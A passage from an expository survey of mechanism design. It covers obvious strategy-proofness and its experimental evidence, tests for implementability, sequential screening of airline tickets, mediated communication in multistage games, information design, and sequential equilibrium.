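| Standard auction | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Auction with $X$ | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| Auction with $X$ | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Serial dictatorship | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| Serial dictatorship | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

All six differences are statistically significant. They are also large, since the winner of a standard auction would earn only about \$4 on average if everyone bid their value. The results for serial dictatorship are perhaps the most striking. Everyone agreed on what the prizes were worth, and the best ranking listed them by value, yet 29% of the submitted rankings contained errors. The most common error was swapping the two best prizes.

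### Live decisions or a clearer view

Li's two auction formats differ in several ways. In the clock auction, bidders decide as the auction runs, see the price rise step by step, and watch rivals drop out. Of these features, only deciding as the auction runs makes honest bidding obviously dominant.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) separated these features by adding intermediate formats to Li's design. In one, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock on which the computer quit for them at that bid. This format is strategically equivalent to a sealed-bid auction, so honesty is dominant but not obviously dominant. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reports that just watching the clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and Li's clock auction. Letting people decide live removed another 12%, which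 was not statistically significant, and showing them when rivals quit accounted for almost 40%.

Zhang suggests that the clock helps because it draws attention to small changes in a bid. Suppose Ann values an object at \$3.50, bids are in whole dollars, and nobody wins if the highest bids tie. Her dominant bid is \$4. To compare it with \$7, she has to consider rival bids of \$4, \$5 and \$6, but to compare it with \$5, she only has to consider a rival bid of \$4, against which the higher bid would win at a loss of 50 cents. The same reasoning leads from any other bid to a better neighbouring bid, and so step by step to \$4. A clock prompts this comparison at every price, whether she is deciding or only watching. Zhang acknowledges another possible explanation, that watching the clock gives people better feedback to learn from.

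Obvious dominance also classifies some games oddly. In a version of one of Zhang's examples, two people each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Picking 10 is clearly best, because each step up adds 1 to her payoff whatever the other person does. But picking 10 may yield only 10, while picking 0 may yield 200, so picking 10 is not obviously dominant. Solving a Sudoku, by contrast, is obviously dominant, since nobody else moves and only the correct solution is rewarded. Li concedes that the definition ignores how hard it is to find the right move, and gives the example of a multiple-choice mathematics quiz.

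Bade and Gonczarowski raise a similar doubt about auctions. Suppose Ann bids for a bottle of wine in one clock auction and, months later, for a violin in another. She values the wine at 4, the violin at 5, and the pair at 9. When the price of the wine reaches 3, quitting is no longer obviously worse than staying, because she might quit and later get the violin for nothing, or stay and lose both. Yet it is hard to believe that the second auction makes her decision in the first less clear.

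The experiment with the intermediate formats suggests that a designer may be able to get much of the clock's benefit without a live auction, by collecting one sealed bid from each bidder and then showing how the clock resolves the bids. But the participants in that experiment had time to learn. In the very first rounds, people who decided live made significantly smaller errors than people who submitted sealed bids. By the second round, people who submitted a sealed bid and then watched the clock were doing better than the live bidders had done at the start. In the auctions with $X$, deciding live gave no advantage even in the first rounds, but by then everyone had ten rounds of experience.

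People applying for a school place or a first hospital job do not get practice rounds. Li later ran serial dictatorship just once per group, with 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as valuable. When people submitted rankings, 40% of the games ended in the wrong outcome, compared with 8% when they took turns.

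## A test on the social choice function itself

By the gradual revelation theorem, a designer who wants truth-telling to be obviously dominant only has to consider gradual trees. But the number of these trees grows exponentially with the number of types, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Xiong replaces the search with a calculation that uses only the types, the utilities and the social choice function. At every stage, the designer works out how much the agents can safely reveal, then checks whether this is ever enough to settle the outcome.

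### Bundling types

Suppose the designer knows that each agent $i$'s type lies in a set $E_i$, so that the type profile lies in the product $E$ of these sets. She wants to ask agent $i$ a question that separates two types $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ in $E_i$. Under obvious dominance, she can do so if each type's worst outcome from honesty is at least as good as its best outcome from imitating the other, where worst and best are taken over the other agents' possible types in $E$. Otherwise she has to bundle the two types by accepting the same answer from both.

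Xiong calls a rule that divides every such set $E$ into cells an *operator*. Let $\gamma(E, \theta)$ be the cell that contains the profile $\theta$. An operator is *consistent* with a solution concept if it never separates two types when honesty fails the concept's test for one of them. It is *achievable* if, starting from the set $\Theta$ of all type profiles, a finite number $N$ of applications isolates every profile, so that $\gamma^{(N)}(\Theta, \theta) = \{\theta\}$. The *canonical operator* divides every set as finely as consistency allows. Under obvious dominance, the designer applies it as follows:

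1. Start with $E = \Theta$.
2. For each agent, compare every pair of her types in $E$, and bundle the two if honesty fails for either.
3. Join bundles that share a type. If 1 belongs with 2 and 2 belongs with 3, all three go together.
4. Divide $E$ into cells, each of which combines one bundle from every agent.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each cell until no cell divides any further.
6. If the outcome is constant on every remaining cell, some tree implements $f$. Otherwise none does.

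Achievability requires separating the type profiles until each cell contains only one, but the designer can stop as soon as every profile in a cell leads to the same outcome. No lie within that cell can change the outcome, so the next round would separate all the remaining types.

### Two votes

Suppose Ann and Bob vote between $y$ and $z$, and $z$ wins only if both want it. If Ann wants $y$, voting honestly guarantees it. If she wants $z$, voting honestly may still give her $y$, but lying always gives her $y$. Honesty therefore passes the test for both of her types, and likewise for Bob's. One round of voting separates all four type profiles, so a simultaneous ballot is enough even when honesty must be obviously dominant.

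Now suppose Carol joins them and the majority wins. If Ann wants $z$ and votes for it, the other two may outvote her and choose $y$. If she votes for $y$, the other two may both vote for $z$, and $z$ wins. Her worst outcome from honesty is worse than her best outcome from lying, so the designer has to bundle her two types. The same holds for Bob and Carol. The first round therefore leaves all eight profiles in a single cell, and further rounds change nothing. Since majority rule does not give the same outcome for all eight, no tree implements it in obviously dominant strategies.

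With two outcomes, the designer can separate a voter's types exactly when one of her two votes would decide the outcome. This explains a result in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*. Bade and Gonczarowski define a *proto-dictatorship*, in which voters move one at a time, each at most once. Each voter before the last is offered either $y$ or $z$, and she can impose that outcome or pass. The last voter chooses between the two. They prove that if both outcomes are possible, every obviously strategy-proof gradual mechanism has this form. Unanimity is a proto-dictatorship because each voter can impose $y$, but no other supermajority rule is.

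Voters can also have different powers. Suppose Ann can impose $y$. If she doesn't, Bob can impose $z$, and if he doesn't, Carol chooses. In the first round, the designer can separate only Ann's types. If Ann wants $z$, either Bob or Carol can then settle the outcome by voting for $z$, so the designer can separate both of their types in the second round.

Obvious strategy-proofness is much more restrictive with three outcomes than with two. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, show that if there are at least three possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any strict order, every obviously strategy-proof game is equivalent to one in which the first voter picks the outcome.

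### Why the test works

Xiong's procedure relies on *monotonicity*, which means that whenever honesty fails the solution concept's test on some set of the others' types, it also fails on every larger set. Obvious dominance is monotonic because enlarging the set can only lower the worst outcome of honesty and raise the best outcome of a lie. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is not monotonic, as the earlier example shows. Honesty gained Ann 3 in one cell and lost her 1 in the other, so honesty failed in the second cell but passed on the whole set.

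Xiong proves that for monotonic concepts that meet two technical conditions, some tree implements $f$ if and only if the canonical operator is achievable. Suppose that a tree implements $f$. Both the tree and the procedure start from $\Theta$. Like the procedure, the tree has to keep together any types that fail the test, so the procedure divides $\Theta$ at least as finely as the tree does. The next round of the procedure then starts from smaller sets, on which honesty passes the test more easily. The procedure therefore divides the types at least as finely as the tree in every round, and if the tree determines the outcome, so does the procedure.

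Conversely, the designer can turn a successful run of the procedure into a tree. In each round, she asks each agent whose types are divided which bundle contains that agent's type, and then publishes the answers.

We can try this on the earlier auction, in which Ann and Bob have values 1, 2 or 3 and Ann wins ties. In the first round, the designer can separate Bob's value of 1 from {2,3}, but has to bundle all of Ann's values, because an honest Ann with value 2 may get a payoff of 0, while imitating either other type may win her the object for 1. If Bob's value is 1, Ann wins and pays 1. Otherwise, the second round separates Ann's value of 1 from {2,3}. If her value is 2 or 3, the third round separates Bob's 2 from his 3, and if his is 3, the fourth does the same for Ann. These are the four questions of the pruned clock auction, in the same order.

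### A short proof of impossibility

Golowich and Li (2021), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, develop a related test that uses one yes-or-no question at a time. They call a question obvious if honest answers to it pass the test for obvious dominance. With finitely many types, a rule has an obviously strategy-proof implementation exactly when the designer can ask an obvious question about every set $E$ with more than one profile.

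To prove that no tree works, it is therefore enough to find one set on which she has no obvious question to ask, whether or not Xiong's procedure leads to it. This is enough because any successful tree would have a first question that splits the set. A question that is obvious on a large set stays obvious on a smaller one, so that first question would be obvious on this set.

For example, suppose three voters choose a policy on a line, and the rule selects the median of their ideal points. On either side of her ideal point, each voter prefers closer policies. When every ideal point is either 1 or 2, the median rule is majority rule, and we have already found a set for majority rule that no obvious question splits. The median rule therefore has no obviously strategy-proof implementation.

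Bade and Gonczarowski determine which rules on the line do have one, provided that the rule always selects a policy that everyone likes best. One voter is a dictator within some central range of policies. To choose a policy outside it, she needs the consent of certain other voters, and their number can only grow as she moves towards an extreme. (They also allow special procedures for deciding between two neighbouring policies.)

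Golowich and Li's algorithm takes a table of every agent's payoff for every true type and every profile of reports. It decides whether a suitable tree exists, and constructs one if so, in less than quadratic time in the size of the table. Checking ordinary strategy-proofness takes linear time. If the designer describes the rule more concisely, as a circuit of logic gates, both problems are co-NP-complete, so neither has an efficient general solution unless P = NP.

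### Agents who cannot rely on their later moves

Under obvious dominance, an agent does not have to work out what others will do, but she still has to plan her own moves. For instance, if White can force a win in chess, any winning strategy is obviously dominant, even if White has to look many moves ahead to find it.

Pycia and Troyan give an example with two people and a hundred objects. One person likes object 100 best and object 1 second best, and on her first move she can take object 1 or pass. Passing is obviously dominant, but if she passes, she may have to wait dozens of moves before she can get either object.

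They therefore study agents with a limited *planning horizon*. At each move, such an agent plans that move and any of her later moves within the horizon. The plan is *simply dominant* if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of taking a different action now. The worst case includes anything that might happen outside the horizon, including her own bad decisions. When she moves again, she can make a new plan.

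If the horizon includes all her later moves, this standard is obvious dominance. If it includes only her next move, Pycia and Troyan call it *one-step dominance*, and if it includes none, *strong obvious dominance*. A shorter horizon makes the standard stricter. Each increase in the number of moves agents can plan makes more social choice functions implementable.

The clock auction satisfies one-step dominance. Suppose a bidder values the object at 4 and the price is 2. If she stays in and plans to leave at her next move, she gets at worst 0, which is also what she gets by leaving now. When the price reaches 3, she revises her plan and stays in again. All her answers are truthful, but the plan that justifies staying at 2 includes a lie at 3. Each plan is used only to justify the current answer, so truth-telling describes what she does at each move and not what she planned earlier.

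Under strong obvious dominance, she plans only her current answer, and the clock auction no longer passes. If she stays in at 2, she might later stay in too long and win at a price of 6. Leaving is not strongly obviously dominant either, because staying might win her the object for 2.

This standard suits people who worry about their own mistakes or whose preferences change over time. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) mentions agents that have to retrain after each move.

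Strong obvious dominance is also monotonic, and Xiong's procedure needs only one change. An agent who names a bundle might later act as any type in it, so the worst outcome from honesty has to be taken over all of those types. Larger bundles make the test harder to pass, and the designer has to repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bundles stop growing.

In the auction with values 1, 2 and 3, the procedure now stops in the second round, when Bob's value is 2 or 3. As before, the designer has to bundle Ann's values 2 and 3. But if Ann's value is 2 and she answers "2 or 3", she might later act as if it were 3 and pay 3 for the object, a loss of 1. Imitating a bidder with value 1 would give her 0, so the designer has to add 1 to the bundle. The designer also cannot separate Bob's two remaining values, and the outcome is still undetermined.

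### Menus and posted prices

Pycia and Troyan describe the trees that remain, assuming that agents may have any strict ranking of their possible results consistent with restrictions such as preferring to pay less. Every strongly obviously strategy-proof mechanism is then equivalent to one in which agents move in turn, each at most once, and choose from a menu that may depend on earlier choices. If an agent could still get any of three or more results, none of which is just a worse version of another, she receives whichever she picks. If there are only two, she may be able to secure only one of them and must otherwise pass. Proto-dictatorships and serial dictatorship are therefore among the mechanisms that remain.

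When there are payments, the menus contain prices. A seller with one object approaches the buyers in turn and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is easy to understand, but with at least two buyers, each of whom may have any of the same three or more values, no such mechanism always gives the object to the buyer who values it most. One-step dominance avoids this inefficiency because, for a single object, it allows the same social choice functions as obvious dominance.

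### Between ordinary and obvious dominance

We can relax strong obvious dominance in two directions, by letting an agent compare outcomes case by case or by letting her rely on her own later moves. Zhang adds *action-proofness*, which does only the first, and so completes this table:

| | Case-by-case comparison | Worst case against best case |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plans all her later moves** | Dominance | Obvious dominance |
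| **Agent plans none of them** | Action-proofness | Strong obvious dominance |

Action-proofness and obvious dominance do not imply each other, but strong obvious dominance implies both.

Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, define conditions between those in the two columns of the top row by dividing the agents into groups. Each agent takes the plans of her own group as given. For each combination of those plans, she compares the worst outcome from honesty with the best outcome from lying, across everything the agents outside her group might do. If all agents form one group, this is ordinary dominance, and if each is alone, it is obvious dominance. The idea is that members of a group may be able to talk before the game and form a shared expectation about how each of them will play.

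This is enough to make majority rule work with three voters. Suppose Ann and Bob form a group and Carol is on her own. Ann and Bob vote without seeing each other's votes, and Carol then hears both votes and casts her own. If Ann wants $z$ and Bob votes for $z$, her honest vote guarantees $z$. If Bob votes for $y$, a lie would guarantee $y$, so honesty cannot do worse. The same reasoning applies if Ann wants $y$, and to Bob. When Carol votes, her vote either decides the outcome or makes no difference, so honesty cannot do worse for her either.

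## Information that arrives over time and actions the agents control

In the game trees so far, each agent knew her whole type before the first move, and the designer turned the agents' answers into an outcome. Many real arrangements differ on both counts. A traveller may book a flight weeks before she knows whether she will need it. A manager chooses how hard to work, whatever he has told the owners. So a report at the start omits what agents learn later, and no report determines what they will do.

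### Tickets with and without a refund

Courty and Li (1998), in *Sequential Screening*, study a seller whose customers learn what they want in two steps. The version published in 2000 gives the example of an airline. One third of the travellers are going on holiday, and their values for a ticket are uniform on [1,2]. The other two thirds are travelling on business, and their trips are equally likely to turn out unimportant, with a value uniform on [0,1], or important, with a value uniform on [2,3]. When booking opens, a traveller knows only her group. She learns her exact value later. The airline observes neither her group nor her value, and carrying a passenger costs it 1.

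Suppose the airline waits until the travellers know their values. Over both groups together, these values are uniform on [0,3], so a price of $p$ earns

$$(p-1)\,\frac{3-p}{3}$$

per potential traveller. This is largest at $p = 2$, where the profit is 1/3. The airline would gain nothing by also asking people which group they belong to, because by now two travellers with the same value want the same thing.

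If the airline sells early, it can offer a ticket for 1.5 without a refund and a ticket for 1.75 that the traveller can return for 1. Each group then expects the following gains:

| | 1.5, no refund | 1.75, refund of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 1.5 − 1.75 = −0.25 |
| Business | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 1.75 − 1.75 = 0 |

A holiday traveller never values the flight at less than 1, so the refund is useless to her and she chooses the first ticket. A business traveller gets a flight worth 2.5 on average if the trip is important and takes the refund if it is not, which makes the second ticket worth 1.75 to her. Business travellers are indifferent, but the airline can get them to choose the second ticket by taking one cent off the first and two cents off the second.

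The airline earns 0.5 on each holiday traveller. On each business traveller it earns 1.75, less an even chance of paying the refund and an even chance of paying for the flight, which leaves 0.75. The average is

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac23 \cdot 0.75 = \tfrac23,$$

twice the profit from selling late. No scheme that people join voluntarily could earn more. Travellers fly exactly when the flight is worth more than it costs, and the airline collects the entire gain.

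The refund of 1 fits a general result by Courty and Li. They show that when one of two groups has higher or more uncertain values, the best menu gives that group a refund equal to the airline's cost of providing the flight. The cheaper ticket has no refund so that business travellers do not buy it. Holiday travellers would never claim a refund of 1, but if their ticket offered one, business travellers would also buy it for 1.5, and profit would fall to 1/2. When the flight is cheap to provide, the airline may want to keep the holiday refund so low that some people fly although their trip is worth less to them than it costs the airline.

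Some travellers regret their purchase because they had to decide before learning their values. A business traveller whose trip turns out unimportant has lost 0.75, and a holiday traveller with a value of 1.2 has lost 0.3. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, ask what a seller should do if buyers can still withdraw after learning their values, and determine when a single posted price is best and when a menu is. Li and Shi (2025), in *Stochastic Sequential Screening*, analyse other settings, in which a seller may gain by delivering the good only with some probability.

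### Two rounds of truthful reports

We can rewrite the two tickets as a mechanism in which the traveller reports her group at booking and her value later. If she reports "holiday", she pays 1.5 and flies regardless of her second report. If she reports "business", she pays 1.75, and the airline flies her if her second report is at least 1 and otherwise refunds her 1.

A business traveller makes the second report honestly because she prefers the flight to the refund exactly when her value is above 1. The table shows that honesty is also optimal in the first report. Its payoffs assume that a traveller who lies about her group then does whatever suits her best, so she cannot gain by lying in both reports either.

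Truthful reports are enough here, but the airline has to collect them as the information arrives. It cannot ask for values at booking. If it asks for both reports at the end, its profit is again 1/3, because travellers can use everything they have learned to decide what to report and whether to buy.

### A mediator in every period

Two papers that appeared in Econometrica (1986), Forges's *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* and Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication*, cover a much larger class of situations. In the version of their model that Sugaya and Wolitzky use, a game lasts a fixed number of periods, and each period has four steps:

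1. Each agent privately observes a signal. Its probabilities can depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Each agent sends a private report to the mediator.
3. The mediator sends each agent a private message.
4. Each agent takes an action.

Payoffs depend on the signals and actions but not on what anyone said. Agents can talk only to the mediator, who does not care about the outcome and can therefore commit to any rule for answering them. The designer takes the signals, actions and payoffs as given and chooses the mediator's rule and the possible reports and messages. The mediator may also receive signals and act, for example by issuing tickets. The airline example is a special case in which only the mediator acts.

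Under *direct communication*, agent $i$ reports a pair $(a_{i,t-1}, s_{i,t})$ in period $t$, consisting of the action she took in the last period and the signal she has just observed. The mediator then recommends an action $a_{i,t}$ from those now open to her. She is *honest* if the pair is true and *obedient* if she takes the recommended action. The report includes her last action because she may be the only one who saw it. For example, an honest manager who idled through March would report in April that she had idled and how many orders had come in.

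Forges proved the revelation principle for this setting under Nash equilibrium. If a Nash equilibrium under any system of reports and messages produces a probability distribution over signals and actions, then honest and obedient play under direct communication is also a Nash equilibrium and produces the same distribution.

### Giving each agent an assistant

The original system of communication may be quite unlike direct communication. Ann might send the mediator coded hints, stay silent in some periods, and receive messages that she has to interpret. Sugaya and Wolitzky explain the proof by giving each agent a personal mediator, whom we can think of as an assistant.

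Each period, Ann tells her assistant what she last did and what she has just observed. The assistant sends the central mediator the report that Ann's equilibrium strategy prescribes, reads the reply, and tells her which action the strategy prescribes. He also makes any random choices the strategy requires. Ann has no reason to mislead him, because she writes his instructions and can change them if she wants him to send a different report.

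We can now merge all the assistants with the central mediator and fix their instructions at the equilibrium strategies. In the resulting direct communication system, Ann reports her last action and new signal to a single mediator, who then recommends an action. If everyone is honest and obedient, play unfolds as in the original equilibrium.

Ann can still lie or disobey, but neither can pay. Let $d$ be any plan for doing so, let $\sigma_A$ be her original strategy, and let $d \circ \sigma_A$ be the strategy of running the assistant's instructions in her head, feeding them the false reports that $d$ prescribes, and following or ignoring the resulting advice as $d$ prescribes. This strategy was available to her in the original game, so

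$$U_A(d \circ \sigma_A,\ \sigma_{-A}) \ \le\ U_A(\sigma_A,\ \sigma_{-A}),$$

where $U_A$ is her expected payoff. The left side is what she gets from $d$ under direct communication, and the right side is what she gets from honesty and obedience. The merger has only removed deviations, since she can no longer rewrite the instructions.

This is the classical proof, except that the mediator can only recommend actions and must wait for each new signal. The proof compares complete strategies from the start of the game, so it does not ensure that a recommendation is worth following after an event that cannot occur in equilibrium. This is a problem under sequential equilibrium.

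### Why the mediator says so little

Under direct communication, the mediator tells an agent which action to take but not why. Explaining why could only add constraints, as with the disclosures discussed earlier.

*Information design in multistage games* (Makris and Renou, 2023) gives an example in which silence matters. Ann chooses $T$ or $B$, and then Bob chooses $L$ or $R$ without seeing her choice. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

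| | Bob plays $L$ | Bob plays $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays $T$** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann plays $B$** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a mediator, Ann plays $B$, which is better for her whatever Bob does, and Bob responds with $R$, so each gets 1. Now suppose a mediator can see Ann's move. The mediator tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend $T$ or $B$ to Ann, then recommends $L$ to Bob if she obeyed and $R$ if she did not.

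Ann obeys. When the mediator recommends $T$, she gets 2 by obeying and 1 by switching to $B$. When the mediator recommends $B$, obeying gives her 3, the most she can get. When Bob hears "$L$", he thinks Ann is equally likely to have played $T$ or $B$. He expects 1 from either $L$ or $R$, so he is willing to obey. Ann's average payoff is 5/2.

If the mediator also told Bob what Ann had played, he would refuse to play $L$ after $B$. Ann would then do best to play $T$, for a payoff of 2, so the extra half comes entirely from Bob's uncertainty about her move.

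The mediator must not speak too early either. If Bob received his recommendation before Ann moved, it could not depend on whether she had obeyed, and she would play $B$. So handing out complete plans at the start is not enough, as Myerson had already pointed out in 1986.

### After a lie

In a gradual revelation mechanism, an agent whose earlier answers exclude her true type may have no honest answer left. When information arrives over time, an agent who has lied still gets new information that she could report honestly, but her earlier lie can interfere with doing so.

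Suppose a business traveller has told the airline that she is going on holiday, and then learns that her value is 2.6. She cannot report this value truthfully if the airline accepts only values between 1 and 2 from holiday travellers. If it accepts any value, she loses nothing by reporting truthfully, because her earlier report about her group no longer affects what she wants.

An earlier lie often continues to matter. For example, a contractor whose costs are low and never change might claim in January that they are high. An honest report in February would expose the lie, so he may prefer to repeat it. The mediator's recommendations also depend on his January report, so he may have good reason to ignore them.

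Myerson avoids the difficulty by requiring honesty and obedience only of agents who have never lied to the mediator. Disobedience does not count as a lie, so the requirement still applies to an agent who ignored a recommendation and admits it in her next report. After a lie, an agent may do whatever is best for her. To check incentives, the designer therefore has to compare honesty with every plan that begins with a lie and continues in any way, including further lies and disobedience.

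Townsend (1988) instead has agents report their whole history of signals and actions in each period, which lets them correct earlier lies. He requires them to be honest and obedient even if they have lied before. If the contractor lied in January, he can say in February that his costs are low and were low in January too. Townsend did this to make incentives easier to check. If honesty is best after every history, the designer only has to make sure that an agent never gains by lying once and then returning to honesty.

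Confessing can be as good for a contractor who has falsely reported high costs as the best continuation of his lie, because the mediator can do for him what he would have done for himself. If he would gain most by keeping up the pretence, the mediator continues to treat him as a high-cost contractor. The option to confess also does not make the first lie more attractive, because he could have continued it anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that allowing confessions does not enlarge the set of outcomes a designer can achieve, so the choice between the two approaches is one of convenience.

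### Contracts that last for many periods

Economists who study dynamic mechanisms rely heavily on direct communication. For example, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) consider mechanisms in which each agent confidentially reports a new type every period, learns only his own allocation, and reports truthfully on path. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote their description of these mechanisms as typical of a literature that cites Myerson and then uses direct mechanisms "without quite claiming that this is without loss of generality".

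They show that the practice is sound when agents only report and the mediator takes all the actions, even under sequential equilibrium. No agent then has to be persuaded to follow an unattractive recommendation after something unexpected happens. Their proof covers games with finitely many types and periods, but much of the applied work assumes a continuum of types.

With direct mechanisms, a seller can work out what a buyer's private information will cost her over a long contract. Suppose a buyer can use one unit of a service per period, and his value for it is

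$$\theta_t = \tfrac12\,\theta_{t-1} + \text{a new shock},$$

where the shocks are independent of everything before them. He knows $\theta_0$, which is uniform on [0,1], when he signs, and learns each later value privately. If his initial value were higher by a small amount $\epsilon$, his value in period $t$ would be higher by $\epsilon/2^t$. He could hide this difference by claiming the lower initial value, so the seller has to leave him a corresponding share of the gains. If a unit costs her $c$, her best rule is to serve him in period $t$ only if

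$$\theta_t - \frac{1 - \theta_0}{2^t} \ \ge\ c.$$

For a buyer with $\theta_0 = 0.6$ to trade, the value has to exceed the cost by 0.4 at first, then by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The contract prevents some worthwhile trades early on but becomes almost efficient.

*Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) describes this as a general pattern when the initial type is a weak predictor of the distant future. The buyer earns a rent only on what he knew when he signed. Neither side knew the later shocks at that point, so the seller could charge him in advance for the expected benefit of learning them. The calculation covers only small lies, and in general the seller must also check that larger ones do not benefit the buyer.

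A designer who cares about efficiency rather than profit can also use reports in every period. In an example from Bergemann and Välimäki's survey, a designer can give an object to one of two bidders now or in the next period. Let Ann's value be 0.5 in both periods. Bob will learn in the next period whether the object is worth 1 or 0 to him, and he now knows that the chance of 1 is 0.6. If everyone values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 of the same payoff today, waiting yields

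$$0.9\,(0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5) = 0.72,$$

which is better than giving the object to Bob now for an expected 0.6, or to Ann for 0.5.

To make the decision, the designer needs honest reports from Bob in both periods. Bergemann and Välimäki's *dynamic pivot mechanism* sets payments so that each bidder's expected payoff equals what she adds to the total. Without Ann the total would be 0.6, so she expects 0.12. Without Bob it would be 0.5, so he expects 0.22. A bidder cannot affect what the other could have achieved alone, so her payoff is highest when the total is highest. Honest reports in each period let the designer maximize the total.

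### Finding the best equilibrium by computer

A designer may also want to find the best equilibrium outcome by some measure, such as the sum of the agents' payoffs. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, compare two kinds of mediator. One sends recommendations but receives no reports from the agents, as in a *correlated equilibrium*. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for the common versions of that concept in game trees. The other kind also receives reports and remembers them. They show that the best equilibrium with this kind of mediator can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

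The construction first adds the mediator to the game tree as another player. Each original move becomes three: the agent reveals her information set or stays silent, the mediator recommends an action, and the agent acts. The revelation principle makes this possible. Without it, the computer would have to consider every possible language for communication between the agents and the mediator.

The new tree could still be exponentially large, because the mediator's memory would have to record every combination of true and false reports. Zhang and Sandholm limit the tree's size in two ways. First, any report an agent makes must be consistent with her earlier reports and the recommendations she received. If she has deviated from them, she must either continue the false story or stop reporting. Second, once one agent has deviated, the others no longer can. Neither limit changes the answer, because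 Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent gain by deviating alone. The tree then needs to track only the actual history and one agent's false story.

The problem becomes easier when the mediator has more to do, because such a mediator has perfect recall. Zhang and Sandholm show that the mediator in a correlated equilibrium instead acts like a player who forgets, as when the firm earlier sent a new clerk to every round. A plan for that mediator is hard to calculate because it has to coordinate decisions made without knowledge of each other. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that many applications of correlated equilibrium, such as a ride-sharing company directing its drivers, would do better to model a mediator who listens and remembers.

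### Designing what people observe

In Makris and Renou's example, the mediator saw Ann's move. If the mediator had to rely on Ann's report instead, the scheme would fail. After a recommendation of $T$, she could play $B$, report $T$, and get 3 when Bob obeyed the resulting recommendation of $L$. Bob would anticipate this and play $R$, so each would again get 1. Ann therefore gains 3/2 from having someone else reveal her move.

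In this *information design* problem, the designer cannot change the available actions, the order of moves or the payoffs, but she can choose what additional signals agents receive, including signals about each other's past actions. Makris and Renou show that she can bring about exactly the outcomes that an omniscient mediator can support. Such a mediator knows everything that has happened and privately recommends an action at every history, and agents who have obeyed so far are willing to keep obeying.

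No such mediator has to exist. In the example, the designer can privately show Ann a signal $t$ or $b$, each with probability 1/2. She then shows Bob a signal $l$ if Ann's action matched her signal and $r$ if it did not. Ann and Bob treat these signals as recommendations, and she again gets 5/2 on average. She could not get more under any information structure, because Bob can always secure 1 by playing $R$.

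The order of moves matters even if nobody originally observes anything. If Bob moved first, a signal to him could not depend on Ann's action, so she would play $B$, he would play $R$, and each would get 1. The two versions have the same payoff table, so a designer could not tell them apart from the table alone.

Makris and Renou prove their theorem by treating the additional signals as messages from a mediator to the players. They add a dummy player who observes every state, signal and action, has no stake in the outcome, and reports to the mediator. This makes the game an ordinary multistage game with communication, so the revelation principle of Forges and Myerson applies. Because the dummy player reports honestly, the mediator is omniscient, and the additional signals become recommendations.

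The theorem also helps an outside observer who does not know what the players knew. Makris and Renou give the example of a central bank's weekly auctions of short-term loans. The auction rules are public, but it is much harder to find out what the banks learn from week to week and what the central bank tells them. An economist can use the omniscient mediator to calculate every pattern of bids consistent with equilibrium under at least one possible account of what the banks learned. Makris and Renou work mainly with Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but the same proof works for any solution concept that has a revelation principle for multistage games. They apply it to two versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

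## Credible behaviour off the path and the failure for sequential equilibrium

Nash equilibrium compares strategies only from the start of the game, so it can include plans for probability-zero events that a player would not carry out if those events occurred. Other players may behave well only because of such plans, and a mediator's whole scheme of recommendations may depend on them.

### A threat that Ann would not carry out

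*Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) gives an example in which Ann chooses $a$, $b$ or $c$, and Bob's only action is to report to a mediator. Bob's type is $x$ or $y$. Ann is either informed, in which case she knows that Bob's type is $x$, or uninformed. The three possible cases are equally likely. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

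| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann uninformed, Bob $x$** | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Ann uninformed, Bob $y$** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann informed, Bob $x$** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the mediator wants Ann to get her best payoff in every case. If she is uninformed, the mediator recommends $a$ when Bob reports $x$ and $c$ when he reports $y$. If she is informed, the mediator recommends $b$ when Bob reports $x$. If she is informed and Bob reports $y$, somebody has lied, and the mediator recommends $a$.

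When Bob's type is $x$, reporting honestly gives him 0 or 1 with equal probability. If he reports $y$ instead, he gets 2 if Ann is uninformed and −1 if she is informed. Both reports give him ½ on average, so he has no reason to lie, and honest and obedient play is a Nash equilibrium.

But an informed Ann knows that Bob's type is $x$. If the mediator recommends $a$, she gets −1 by obeying and 1 by playing $b$. Once Bob expects her to play $b$, he gets 3/2 from reporting $y$, so the scheme fails. Gerardi and Myerson show that if Ann has to act sensibly after every message, no system of communication lets her achieve anything in this game that she could not achieve without one.

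### Beliefs from vanishing mistakes

Kreps and Wilson proposed *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 to exclude plans of this kind. A sequential equilibrium specifies a strategy for each player and, at each information set, the player's beliefs about which history has occurred. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality.** From every information set onwards, on path or off, the player's strategy is best for her given her beliefs and the others' strategies.
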